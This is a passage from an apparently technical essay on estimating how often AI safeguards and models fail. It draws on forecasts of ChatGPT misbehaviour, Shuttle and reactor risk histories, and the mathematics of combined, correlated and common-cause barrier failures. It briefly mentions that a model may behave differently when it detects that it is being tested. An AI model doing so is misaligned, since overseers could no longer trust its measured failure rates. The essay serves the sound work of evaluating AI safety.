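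These forecasts also show that a small absolute error can hide a miss by a large factor. For fabricated facts, the team forecast 127.2 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 322.3. The absolute error, 195 cases per 100,000, is almost six times that for calculator hacking. Yet of the two forecasts, only the one for fabricated facts gave planners the right order of magnitude. Williams and colleagues judge their forecasts mainly by the factor by which they miss, because a large factor changes how much of a harm people should expect.

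A much cruder method did about as well overall. It assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The crude method's largest miss was a factor of five or six, well below 21. The simulation's advantage was mainly in the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and it was more accurate in eight of them. So it is most useful when a new model behaves differently, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

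The team traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the service perfectly. They say they have since fixed a mismatch that they suspect was the main cause. Explaining past errors is much easier than avoiding new ones, so an analyst should wait for new forecasts before using the smaller factor.

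The team also found that, for a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes in the system's instructions may explain part of this. A forecast that is right one week can therefore be wrong in another, so a developer who states a failure rate for the whole life of a model should allow for more than the error measured over two weeks.

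The study covered only a limited part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding business customers, outside developers' applications, and conversations with attached files. The observed rates also depend on the grader's judgments. If the grader regularly missed a type of misbehaviour, it would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the two would still agree.

Rare failures are the most serious omission. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than confirming that a known one is absent. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind once it appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. For a known failure, the simple 3/n limit would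 be about 1 in 233,000.

### The Space Shuttle

The best-known comparison of estimates with a record of catastrophic failures comes from spaceflight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. According to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*, the fleet flew 135 missions and had two fatal accidents. That is a rate of about 1 in 68.

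Two accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely. If the risk had been the same on every flight, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 5%. But even the bottom of that range is some 180 times management's figure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% at 1 in 100. (These are illustrative calculations.)

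Engineers' estimates aren't always reliable either. For a mission failure caused by the main engines alone, Feynman collected estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from NASA engineers at the Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. Management again said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's estimate was thus at least a hundred times lower than the consultant's.

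The flight record before the accident could not have settled the argument. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and 24 flights without a loss put an upper limit of about 12% on the probability of failure, which is consistent with all of these estimates. John Shannon, who later managed the programme, told Florida Today, in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE, that "there was no way to know at the time" what the true risk was. But NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets carried no crew, but it would have given them a far better idea of the possible error than their own 24 successful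 flights.

Feynman's account of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters shows how people can misread a margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, and nobody understood what controlled it. Officials predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to data points that lay up to twice above and twice below the curve, so scatter alone could account for a factor of two out of the three. The strength of the gas stream was also unpredictable. In info-gap terms, the officials had calculated how much error they could tolerate, then treated the answer as evidence that the error was smaller.

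### The Reactor Safety Study

The Shuttle's managers gave a single number. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study did better by estimating the probability that a nuclear reactor's core would melt and stating that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 5. A review group set up by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised the method but concluded that a factor of 5 was too small (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group could not say what the right factor was, or even whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk.

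Lewis and colleagues had several reasons. The data were thin, the study had not carried every uncertainty through to the final result, and some of the statistics were wrong. In one calculation, the study estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. It got one in a trillion by treating the rods as independent, and one in a million by assuming that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time. It then took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the two numbers is about one in two million, some 500 times higher than the study's figure.

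That example is a reason to be careful with the scale recommended above for rare failures. A factor is a sensible measure of how far an estimate may be wrong, but the midpoint of a logarithmic range is not necessarily a good estimate. An absurdly low value at one end greatly lowers that midpoint but barely changes the ordinary average. For such cases, the reviewers advised stating only bounds instead of a single number, provided that the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

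The reviewers had some operating data for one input to the calculation. In a combined record of 659 reactor-years, a test had found one reactor's emergency shutdown system inoperable. They used this record to derive a failure probability four to five times the study's estimate. A single event is weak evidence, and it concerns only one input, so it doesn't show that the overall result was wrong by the same factor.

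A report for EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity companies, argued that the study's average was probably too high by a factor of 12 and could not be too low by as much as a factor of 4. It also found the study's error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The report disagreed with the reviewers about the likely direction of the error but agreed that the authors had been too confident. Careful analysts who try to state their own uncertainty can still understate it, so an error bound that comes only from the people who made the estimate should be widened somewhat.

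### When forecasters disagree

For the gravest AI risks, there is no later record to compare estimates with, and disagreement between forecasters can look like a substitute for that record. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high.

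If a single true probability exists, this 250-fold gap means that at least one of the groups is wrong by a factor of about 16 or more, because 16 is roughly the square root of 250 and no value is within a smaller factor of both estimates. The gap sets no upper limit on the error, since the true value is unknown and could lie outside the range between the estimates. It also doesn't show which group is further off. An analyst who allowed a factor of 250 because of this gap would be treating disagreement between forecasters as a measure of their error.

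Part of the disagreement may reflect how much experts know rather than how large they think the risk is. Lohn separates an expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen from the certainty that it won't, and treats the remainder as ignorance. Someone who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of its absence may answer "0.25". Someone who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of its absence and otherwise ignorant may give the same answer, because the evidence they have splits one to three. The first estimate leaves little room for error, but the second could be wrong by almost any amount. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is. Knowing the strength of the evidence would help an analyst choose an error bound, which a single probability can't do.

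### Carrying past errors over to a new model

A developer about to release a model would like to use the errors of earlier forecasts to estimate how wrong the new one might be. The simplest argument for doing so uses ranks. Suppose the new forecast is as likely as any of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 to have the largest error. Then its error has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all of theirs, and allowing a factor of 21 would cover it about 95% of the time.

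That argument treats the 20 forecasts as independent evidence, although they came from one simulation of one model. A flaw in the simulation could make many of them wrong at once. If the release is the proper unit, OpenAI has only three data points, and the chance that the next release has a larger error than any so far is 1 in 4, assuming the releases are comparable. Three releases are enough for a rough estimate of the typical error, but they give very little idea of the worst one.

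Comparability is the harder condition to meet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The kind of task also matters. Sheahan and Carroll replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and found errors about 37 times larger for six categories linked to agentic work than for the rest. In agentic work, a model uses tools to carry out tasks, and a factor learned from ordinary chat would be badly wrong for those categories. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a new model may be better at detecting this.

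The Reactor Safety Study made the same kind of transfer between machines that are better understood than AI models. It examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred, without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an automatic pump trip in one of the two had cut the calculated probability of a core melt after one type of fault by a factor of 10, and that many of the other reactors had no such trip. Safeguards can differ between AI models in the same way, so an error measured with one set of safeguards may not apply to a model with another.

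Risk also falls unevenly with experience. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to estimate in retrospect how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mostly after the accidents had revealed its main causes, and by the end it was almost 10 times lower. It sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for performance. Likewise, a developer's long record of small forecasting errors may come from a period in which the main cause of a serious failure had not yet appeared.

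Past errors are most useful for failures that are common, measured in the same way as before, and found in a model close to its predecessor. They are least useful for catastrophic misuse or loss of control, where nobody has compared enough forecasts with outcomes to know the typical error. For these estimates, an analyst can leave the size of the error unspecified, report the largest error factor the conclusion tolerates, and show which past forecasting errors fall within it. A tenfold margin like A's would have covered all but one of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, but the Shuttle managers' estimate was off by far more than that.

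Where some record does exist, the analyst can build it into the info-gap model by giving each estimate its own typical factor s and requiring

|ln(p/e)| ≤ h × ln s

so that h = 1 means an error of typical size for that estimate. This can reverse the ranking of A and B once more. Suppose B comes from a well-established measurement that is typically off by a factor of 1.1, and A is an expert's guess of a kind that is typically off by a factor of 20. B then tolerates an error of about 2.3 times the typical size on this logarithmic scale, and A only about 0.8 times.

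## The worst case when several estimates are combined

A safety conclusion usually depends on several estimates, and the effect of their errors depends on how the calculation combines them. If three probabilities are each twice as high as estimated, the overall failure probability is eight times as high as estimated when the calculation multiplies them, but only twice as high when it adds them.

The calculations below assume that failures are independent, which can make risk look lower than it is. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) cites a reanalysis of a pressure tank showing that this assumption had made the estimated failure probability too low. Figures without a named source are illustrations.

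### The upper corner of the box

If an analyst gives every estimate a lower and an upper bound and allows any combination of errors within those bounds, the possible values form a box set. With two estimates the box is a rectangle, and at its upper-right corner both probabilities are at their upper bounds.

In most systems, the overall failure probability never falls when one of the inputs rises. The worst case is then the upper corner of the box, where every input is at its upper bound. Raising the inputs one at a time leads from any other point in the box to this corner without ever lowering the overall probability, so no other point can be worse. An analyst therefore needs only one calculation for each horizon of uncertainty h.

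Engineers call a system coherent if it behaves this way and has no irrelevant parts. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes the main condition, which is that an additional failure never improves the system's state and a repair never worsens it. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) relies on the same property to calculate limits efficiently from corners.

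Two formulas cover the basic arrangements. If harm requires all n barriers to fail, the multiplication rule for two independent barriers extends to n of them:

P(all fail) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

If any one failure is enough, it is easier to start from the cases in which nothing fails. Each part survives with probability 1 − p, so:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

Both results rise with every input, so the worst case for each occurs when every input is at its upper bound. In Ben-Haim's two-unit example, the joint failure probability had an error separate from those in the individual probabilities. Independence removes that separate error because the individual probabilities then determine the joint probability.

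### Three barriers and ten routes

Suppose a developer has three barriers against some misuse of a model, and estimates that each fails with probability 0.05. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If the true probabilities are all 0.1, the chance is 0.001, eight times as high. If the highest tolerated chance is 0.001, the risk is still tolerable when all three estimates are too low by a factor of 2, but not by more.

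More generally, if each of n estimates is too low by a factor k, their product is too low by k^n, as long as no probability reaches 1. If P is the estimated product and c the tolerated level, the largest common factor that the conclusion tolerates is:

k = (c/P)^(1/n)

If the overall estimate is one-eighth of the tolerated level, that factor of 8 has to cover the combined error in all three barriers' estimates. One estimate could be too low by a factor of 8 if the other two were exact, or two could be too low by factors of 4 and 2 if the third were exact.

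OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT give a rough idea of whether this margin is large enough, although they did not concern safeguards. If all three barrier estimates were too low by the median error of those forecasts, a factor of 1.5, the joint failure probability would be about 0.0004, and the system would still pass. If one estimate of 0.05 were too low by a factor of 21, as large as the worst error in those forecasts, that barrier would be certain to fail. Even if the other two worked exactly as estimated, the joint failure probability would then be 0.0025, and the system would fail the test.

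If the barriers fail independently, adding a fourth at 0.05 helps even though errors grow faster. Doubling every estimate now multiplies the product by 16, but the estimated product also falls to about 0.000006. Every estimate can therefore be too low by a factor of about 3.6, up from 2, before the product exceeds the tolerable level.

A single barrier with an estimated failure probability of 0.000125 would tolerate an error of a factor of 8, four times as much as each of the three barriers at 0.05. But an estimate that small is much harder to establish. Putting a 95% upper limit of 0.000125 on the failure probability takes about 24,000 independent trials without a failure, whereas a limit of 0.1 on one of the three barriers takes only 29.

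Errors grow more slowly when harm can arrive by separate routes. If there are ten routes, each with an estimated probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − 0.999^10, or 0.00996. If every probability is really 0.002, that chance is 0.0198, almost double. Because the probabilities are small, two routes rarely lead to harm on the same occasion, and the total is close to the sum of the probabilities. Jahanian notes that in a coherent system this sum is never below the true total, so using it is a safe simplification.

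If the tolerated level is again eight times the overall estimate, the estimates for the ten routes can all be too low by a factor of about 8.3 before the true probability exceeds that level, compared with a factor of 2 for the three barriers. A single bad estimate also matters less for the routes. Underestimating one route tenfold makes the total too low by a factor of about 2, while doing the same for one barrier (say 0.005 instead of 0.05) makes the product too low by a factor of 10.

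Measuring errors in absolute terms reverses the comparison. Adding 0.005 to every estimate raises the three-barrier result by a third and makes the ten-route result almost six times as high.

### Exposure over many tasks

A model that performs many tasks has a new chance to fail at each one. If the failure probability per task is p and there are N independent tasks, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small

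The product Np is the expected number of failures. Jahanian uses the same exponential form for equipment, where an unrepaired part with a constant failure rate λ is faulty by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

A failure probability of one in a million per task gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a million tasks. If the estimate is too low by a factor of three, the chance is 95%. This chance grows by only half because it cannot exceed 1, but the expected number of failures triples, from one to three. When failures are this common, the expected number is a better measure of harm than the chance of at least one.

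When far less than one failure is expected, the chance of any failure is almost proportional to p, the failure probability per task. To keep that chance below 1% over a million tasks, p must be below about 1 in 100 million. Confirming this by testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure, 300 times as many tasks as the model is meant to perform.

The number of tasks is also an estimate. If users give the model twice as many tasks as planned, and the failure probability per task is three times the estimate, the expected number of failures rises from one to six, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.8%.

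Errors that compound when estimates are multiplied can matter much more when there are many attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts a year against the three barriers. On the original estimates, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 12%. If each barrier fails twice as often as estimated, the chance is 63%. A decision-maker who tolerates a probability of 0.001 per attempt might never accept the yearly risk it implies.

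### When the upper corner is not the answer

Sometimes a failure in one place prevents a worse outcome elsewhere. Jahanian gives the example of a gas pipe with an isolation valve that closes when gas leaks. If the valve fails to close and something ignites the gas, there is an explosion. If it does close, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve has to open. If the relief valve fails, the pipe bursts next to a permanent source of ignition. Write L, V, I and R for the probabilities of a leak, of the isolation valve failing, of ignition and of the relief valve failing. The probability of an explosion is then:

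L × [V × I + (1 − V) × R]

Jahanian sets all four to 0.05, which gives 0.0025, and V then makes no difference. But if R is larger than I, a higher V lowers the risk, so the worst case occurs when V, the value for the isolation valve, is at its lower bound. An automatic shutdown for an AI agent could behave the same way if stopping the agent halfway through a task does damage.

The explosion probability changes linearly with each of the four inputs when the other three stay fixed. The worst case is therefore still at a corner of the box, and the analyst can find it by checking all 16 corners.

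Some combinations in the box may also be impossible. Suppose 50% of attacks on a system use method A, 30% use method B and 20% use method C, and these methods succeed 1%, 2% and 5% of the time. The overall success rate is 2.1%. If each share may be wrong by ten percentage points, the upper corner has shares of 60%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 130% and give a success rate of 2.9%. In the true worst case, ten points move from method A to method C, and the success rate is 2.5%. If the tolerated level is 2.7%, a test that used the impossible corner would reject a system that passes in the true worst case.

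Setting every estimate to its upper bound can understate the worst case for a conditional probability, because raising the denominator lowers the result. For example, if an estimated 100 in 10,000 sessions contain an attack and 2 in 10,000 contain a successful one, the estimated probability that an attack succeeds is 2/100, or 2%. If each figure may be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, setting both to their upper bounds gives 4/200, which is still 2%. The worst case is 4/50, or 8%, which combines the highest numerator with the lowest denominator.

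The calculated range can also be too wide when a quantity appears more than once in a formula. If a monitor misses an attack with probability p, the chance that it misses the attack on one pass and catches it on a second, independent pass is p(1 − p). Suppose p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 1 − p also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Careless interval arithmetic multiplies the two lowest values and the two highest, which gives a range from 0.16 to 0.36. But p would have to be 0.6 and 0.4 at the same time for the result to reach 0.36.

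The true range is 0.24 to 0.25. Checking only the end points of p doesn't find it, because both give 0.24 and the maximum is in the middle, at p = 0.5. The straight-line argument fails here because p multiplies itself. Rewriting the formula so that p appears only once solves the problem:

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

The squared term lies between 0 and 0.01, which gives the correct range directly. A quantity can appear more than once in a worst-case calculation without causing an error if increasing it moves the result in the same direction at every appearance. For example, two independent monitors with the same unknown miss probability p both miss with probability p², so the worst case is the square of the highest possible p.

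Fault trees can cause a similar problem. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines them so that one event can feed several gates (the points in the diagram where failures combine). If an analyst works through such a tree gate by gate and multiplies probabilities as if the branches were independent, the calculation treats one shared event as several separate events.

For more complicated formulas, a computer can search for the worst case, but a search that only tries many combinations may miss it. Li illustrates this with a system that works only if both of its components work. One component has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. Li wants a lower limit, at 90% confidence, on the system's reliability. For these results, that limit is the lowest reliability at which the chance of passing all 14 tests would still be about 10%.

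A search for the worst case might settle on two components that are each 85% reliable, which makes the system 72% reliable. The system's reliability could actually be as low as 68%, if the less-tested component is 68% reliable and the other is perfect. Li's method divides the possibilities into cells, calculates limits that hold throughout each cell, and discards a cell only when those limits rule out a worse case there. If this search stops early, the reliability it reports is too low rather than too high.

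Using a separate confidence limit for each component gives a system reliability of only 42%, because it puts both components at their limits at once. A box set, which allows every error to reach its limit at the same time, can therefore be much too pessimistic about errors that come from chance alone. Sets that exclude this combination give a milder worst case.

### Finding the estimate that matters most

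An analyst who can afford to improve only one estimate needs to know which error affects the result most. A small fault tree from *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) is enough to show how. A road trip fails if both the phone and the car fail, and the car fails if either its engine or its battery fails. With invented probabilities of 0.2 for the phone, 0.01 for the engine and 0.04 for the battery, the trip fails with probability:

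0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.04)] = 0.0099

The table changes one estimate at a time. Its last two columns give each estimate its own error factor, assuming the traveller knows the phone well but barely knows the engine.

| Part | Estimate | Added risk if 0.01 too low | Added risk if true value is double | Allowed factor | Trip risk at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0099 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
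| Engine | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 10 | 0.027 |
| Battery | 0.04 | 0.0020 | 0.0079 | 2 | 0.018 |

The battery matters most if every estimate is wrong by the same absolute amount, the phone matters most if every estimate is wrong by the same factor, and the engine matters most if the allowed errors differ between estimates.

Reliability engineers have standard measures for the equal-error cases. Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which the overall failure probability rises as one input rises. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, show that it equals the overall probability when the corresponding part has failed minus the overall probability when it hasn't. For the engine, this is 0.2 − 0.008 = 0.192. Criticality importance multiplies Birnbaum's measure by the input and divides by the overall probability, which gives the percentage rise in the overall probability for a 1% rise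 in the input. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, proves that ranking inputs by Birnbaum's measure amounts to assuming equal absolute changes in all of them, and ranking by criticality importance amounts to assuming equal proportional changes.

Borgonovo also warns against using Birnbaum's measure to compare inputs with different units, such as a yearly frequency and a probability. The warning applies to SaferAI's cyberattack models, whose four factors have different units. Criticality importance has no units, but it gives all four factors the same score, because the result is just their product and a 1% rise in any factor raises it by 1%. The factors can therefore be ranked only by how wrong each one may be.

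Haugen and Rausand advise analysts to start with rough estimates, calculate Birnbaum's measure, and then spend most of their time finding good data for the inputs that score highest. They also suggest that an input's importance should perhaps depend on the uncertainty in its estimate, which Birnbaum's measure ignores. A worst-case test can more directly start at the upper corner and return one estimate at a time to its original value. With all three allowed errors at once, the trip fails with probability 0.052. Confirming the phone's estimate would lower this worst case to 0.034, the battery's to 0.041 and the engine's to 0.027. If the tolerated level is 0.03, only better data on the engine could bring the worst case below it without changes to the other estimates, and only if the data supported the original estimate.

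Jahanian works through a larger tree for an industrial safety system that detects a hazard and closes two valves. The system fails if both valves fail or if both of its detection paths fail. One path contains two sensors and a controller, and the other contains a third sensor and a relay. Jahanian calculates a failure probability of 0.000045 for the system, of which 0.000043 comes from both valves failing. Doubling both valve estimates almost quadruples the total, while doubling all three sensor estimates raises it by only 11%.

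The relay's estimated failure probability is about 1 in 2 million, and even a hundredfold error in it would change the total by less than 1%. But if the relay were certain to fail, the total would be about 50 times as high, because the system would depend on the other detection path alone. An analyst can safely ignore the relay's estimate only with good reason to believe that it is not wrong by a factor of many thousands. A long service record may provide that reason for a relay, but an analyst may have no such reason to trust an equally small estimate for a new AI safeguard.

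## When barriers fail together

Even exact knowledge of how often each barrier fails does not determine how often they all fail together. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach the three barriers of the previous section, and each barrier misses exactly 500 of them, or 5%. If the barriers are independent, about one request gets past all three. If all three miss the same 500, then 500 requests get through, and if no request is on all three lists of misses, none does. (Calculations without a named source are again illustrations.)

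### The Fréchet bounds

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet gave his name to the limits on what dependence can do. If n barriers fail with probabilities p1, …, pn, then:

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

The upper bound holds because the most reliable barrier fails on every occasion when all of them fail, so joint failures cannot be more common than its failures. For the lower bound, note that all the barriers fail unless at least one works. Barrier i works with probability 1 − pi, and the chance that at least one works is no greater than the sum of these probabilities. Therefore:

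P(all fail) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p1) + … + (1 − pn)] = p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)

Tightening either bound requires information about how the barriers' failures depend on one another. The probability that all the barriers fail equals the upper bound if the most reliable barrier fails only when all the others do, and the lower bound if the times when the barriers work overlap as little as possible.

If three barriers each have a failure probability of 0.05, the sum of those probabilities minus 2 is negative, so the probability that all three fail together can be anything from 0 to 0.05. The upper bound is 400 times the 0.000125 that independence would give. Doubling all three estimates under independence made the joint probability only eight times as large. If the tolerated level is 0.001, an analyst who allows for every possible kind of dependence must reject the system even if all three estimates are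 exactly right. Adding a fourth barrier would lower the upper bound only if its failure probability were below 0.05.

Testing barriers in pairs narrows the range. Eslamimehr proposes an architecture for AI safeguards called SAGE, and Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the exact formula for two barriers whose failures have correlation r:

P(both fail) = p1 × p2 + r × √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

If two barriers each fail with probability 0.05 and their failures have correlation r, the probability that both fail is 0.0025 + 0.0475r. A correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to miss in a small test, almost triples that probability compared with independent failures.

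With three barriers, knowing the exact probability that each pair fails together does not determine the probability that all three do. Suppose each barrier fails with probability 0.05 and each pair fails together with probability 0.0025, as independence predicts. The probability that all three fail together could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.0025. It is 0.0025 if the third barrier fails whenever any two do, which is 20 times the value for three independent barriers.

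### When one failure is enough

Dependence has the opposite effect if any single failure causes harm. The bounds are then:

max(p1, …, pn) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn)

The ten routes to harm from the previous section each have a probability of 0.001, so the probability that at least one leads to harm is between 0.001 and 0.01. If the routes are independent, it is 0.00996, close to the maximum. If they tend to lead to harm on the same occasions, it is lower. The expected number of harmful events is still 0.01, so harm occurs on fewer occasions, but several events may happen together.

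Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) publish bounds for this kind of system in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They propose three layers of checks for an AI agent, such as a robot in a care home. One layer checks the agent's plan, another its surroundings and the third its movements, and the agent is safe only if all three work. In their worked example, the layers fail with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. These add up to 0.23, so the paper correctly puts the probability that the agent is safe at 0.77 or more, however the failures depend on one another.

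A tighter bound in the same paper is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues assume that each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02, add the three overlaps to 0.77 and present the result, 0.83, as a lower bound. The inclusion–exclusion rule gives the exact value:

P(at least one fails) = sum of single failures − sum of pair overlaps + triple overlap

They set the triple overlap at 0.004, so the chance of at least one failure is 0.23 − 0.06 + 0.004 = 0.174. The agent is therefore safe with probability 0.826, as their table shows. This is below the supposed minimum because the faulty bound leaves out the triple overlap. An analyst who doesn't know the triple overlap can still find a valid lower bound, because that overlap is never larger than the smallest pair overlap. Adding only the two largest pair overlaps to 0.77 gives a bound of 0.81.

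Bensalem and colleagues also warn that the true risk rises as the layers share more failures. In a system that any single failure can bring down, this holds only if the shared failures add to the existing ones, which would also raise each layer's own failure rate. If those rates stay fixed, sharing more failures lowers the system's risk.

### Shared causes

When harm requires every barrier to fail, the most obvious danger is a single event that disables them all. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Barriers around an AI model could fail together if they all depend on the same underlying model, training data or written policy.

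A common-cause model separates such events from other failures. Suppose a shared cause occurs with probability at most γ (gamma). When it is absent, the barriers fail independently, with probabilities of at most p1, …, pn. When it is present, the worst possibility is that all of them fail. Adding the two cases gives a bound that Eslamimehr proves:

P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p1 × … × pn

The table applies it to barriers that each fail with probability 0.05 when the shared cause is absent.

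| Number of barriers | Joint failure if independent | Upper bound with γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.01012 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.01001 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.01000 |

With three barriers, the bound is about 81 times the independent value. Adding barriers brings the bound closer to 0.01 but never below it. Eslamimehr concludes that an analyst who wants to guarantee a tolerated level must first show that γ is no higher than that level. If γ is higher, improving individual barriers cannot make the guarantee possible.

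The true risk may be lower than the bound, because some barriers may keep working when the shared cause occurs. An extra barrier can then reduce the true risk considerably while barely lowering the bound. To count that reduction, an analyst needs evidence of how the barrier performs when the shared cause is present.

Reliability engineers often express γ as a fraction of each part's failures, called the beta factor. If each barrier's overall failure probability is 0.05 and γ is 0.01, the beta factor is 20%. Much smaller beta factors can also matter. At 1%, γ would be 0.0005, and the probability that three such barriers all fail would be about 0.0006, five times the probability if they failed independently.

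### Dependence inside an info-gap model

An info-gap model can treat γ as one more uncertain estimate. Suppose the analyst estimates γ at 0.0005 and the three barriers' failure probabilities, in the absence of the shared cause, at 0.05 each. All four estimates may be too low by a factor k, and the tolerated level is 0.001. Eslamimehr's bound rises with every input, so the worst case is the upper corner of the box:

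0.0005k + (1 − 0.0005k) × (0.05k)³ ≤ 0.001

This holds for k up to about 1.36. Without a shared cause, the limit for the same three barriers was 2. A fourth barrier raises the limit to 1.85, compared with 3.6 if the barriers were independent. However many barriers the developer adds, the limit cannot exceed 2, because at k = 2 γ alone reaches the tolerated level.

The analyst can instead make the joint failure probability itself uncertain, as Ben-Haim did for his two units. Let d measure how far it lies between independence and complete overlap, so that for barriers with equal failure probabilities p:

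P(all fail) = (1 − d) × pⁿ + d × p

For two barriers, d equals the correlation r. For the three barriers at 0.05, if the separate estimates are exact, the joint failure probability stays within 0.001 as long as d is below about 0.018, which is less than 2% of the way from independence to complete overlap. An info-gap model can let the errors in the separate estimates and in the dependence both grow with h, each on its own scale.

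Testers can avoid modelling how barrier failures depend on each other by running all the barriers together and counting joint failures. About 3,000 independent trials without a joint failure would put the 95% upper limit on its probability at 0.001, for requests like those in the test. If testers assume that the barriers fail independently, the 29 trials per barrier from the previous section would seem to be enough, because three limits of 0.1 multiply to 0.001, so much of a layered system's apparent strength can come from that assumption.

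### Independently written programs

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. The plan depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

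Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight or more failing together anywhere in a million tests would be only about 1 in 5,000. The embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the paper's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Supporters of the multi-version method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

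No single event disabled the programs. A likely explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, and the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed programs fail together, as Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, explains. If q is the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, two such programs both fail on it with probability q². Averaged over all inputs:

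P(both fail) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The probability that all barriers fail together equals the product of their individual failure probabilities only if every input is equally hard. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard, and each of three barriers misses half of those at random but catches every easy one. Each barrier then misses 5% of requests, but all three miss 1.25%, which is 100 times the rate if they failed independently. A fourth such barrier would halve the joint miss rate, compared with a twentyfold reduction under independence.

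*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Across 48 programs there were 429 cases of coincident failure, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Failures were similar even across different agents and programming languages, and much of the similarity came from a few weaknesses in the specification. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures considerably, so redundancy can be worth having even when a calculation that assumes independence greatly exaggerates its value.

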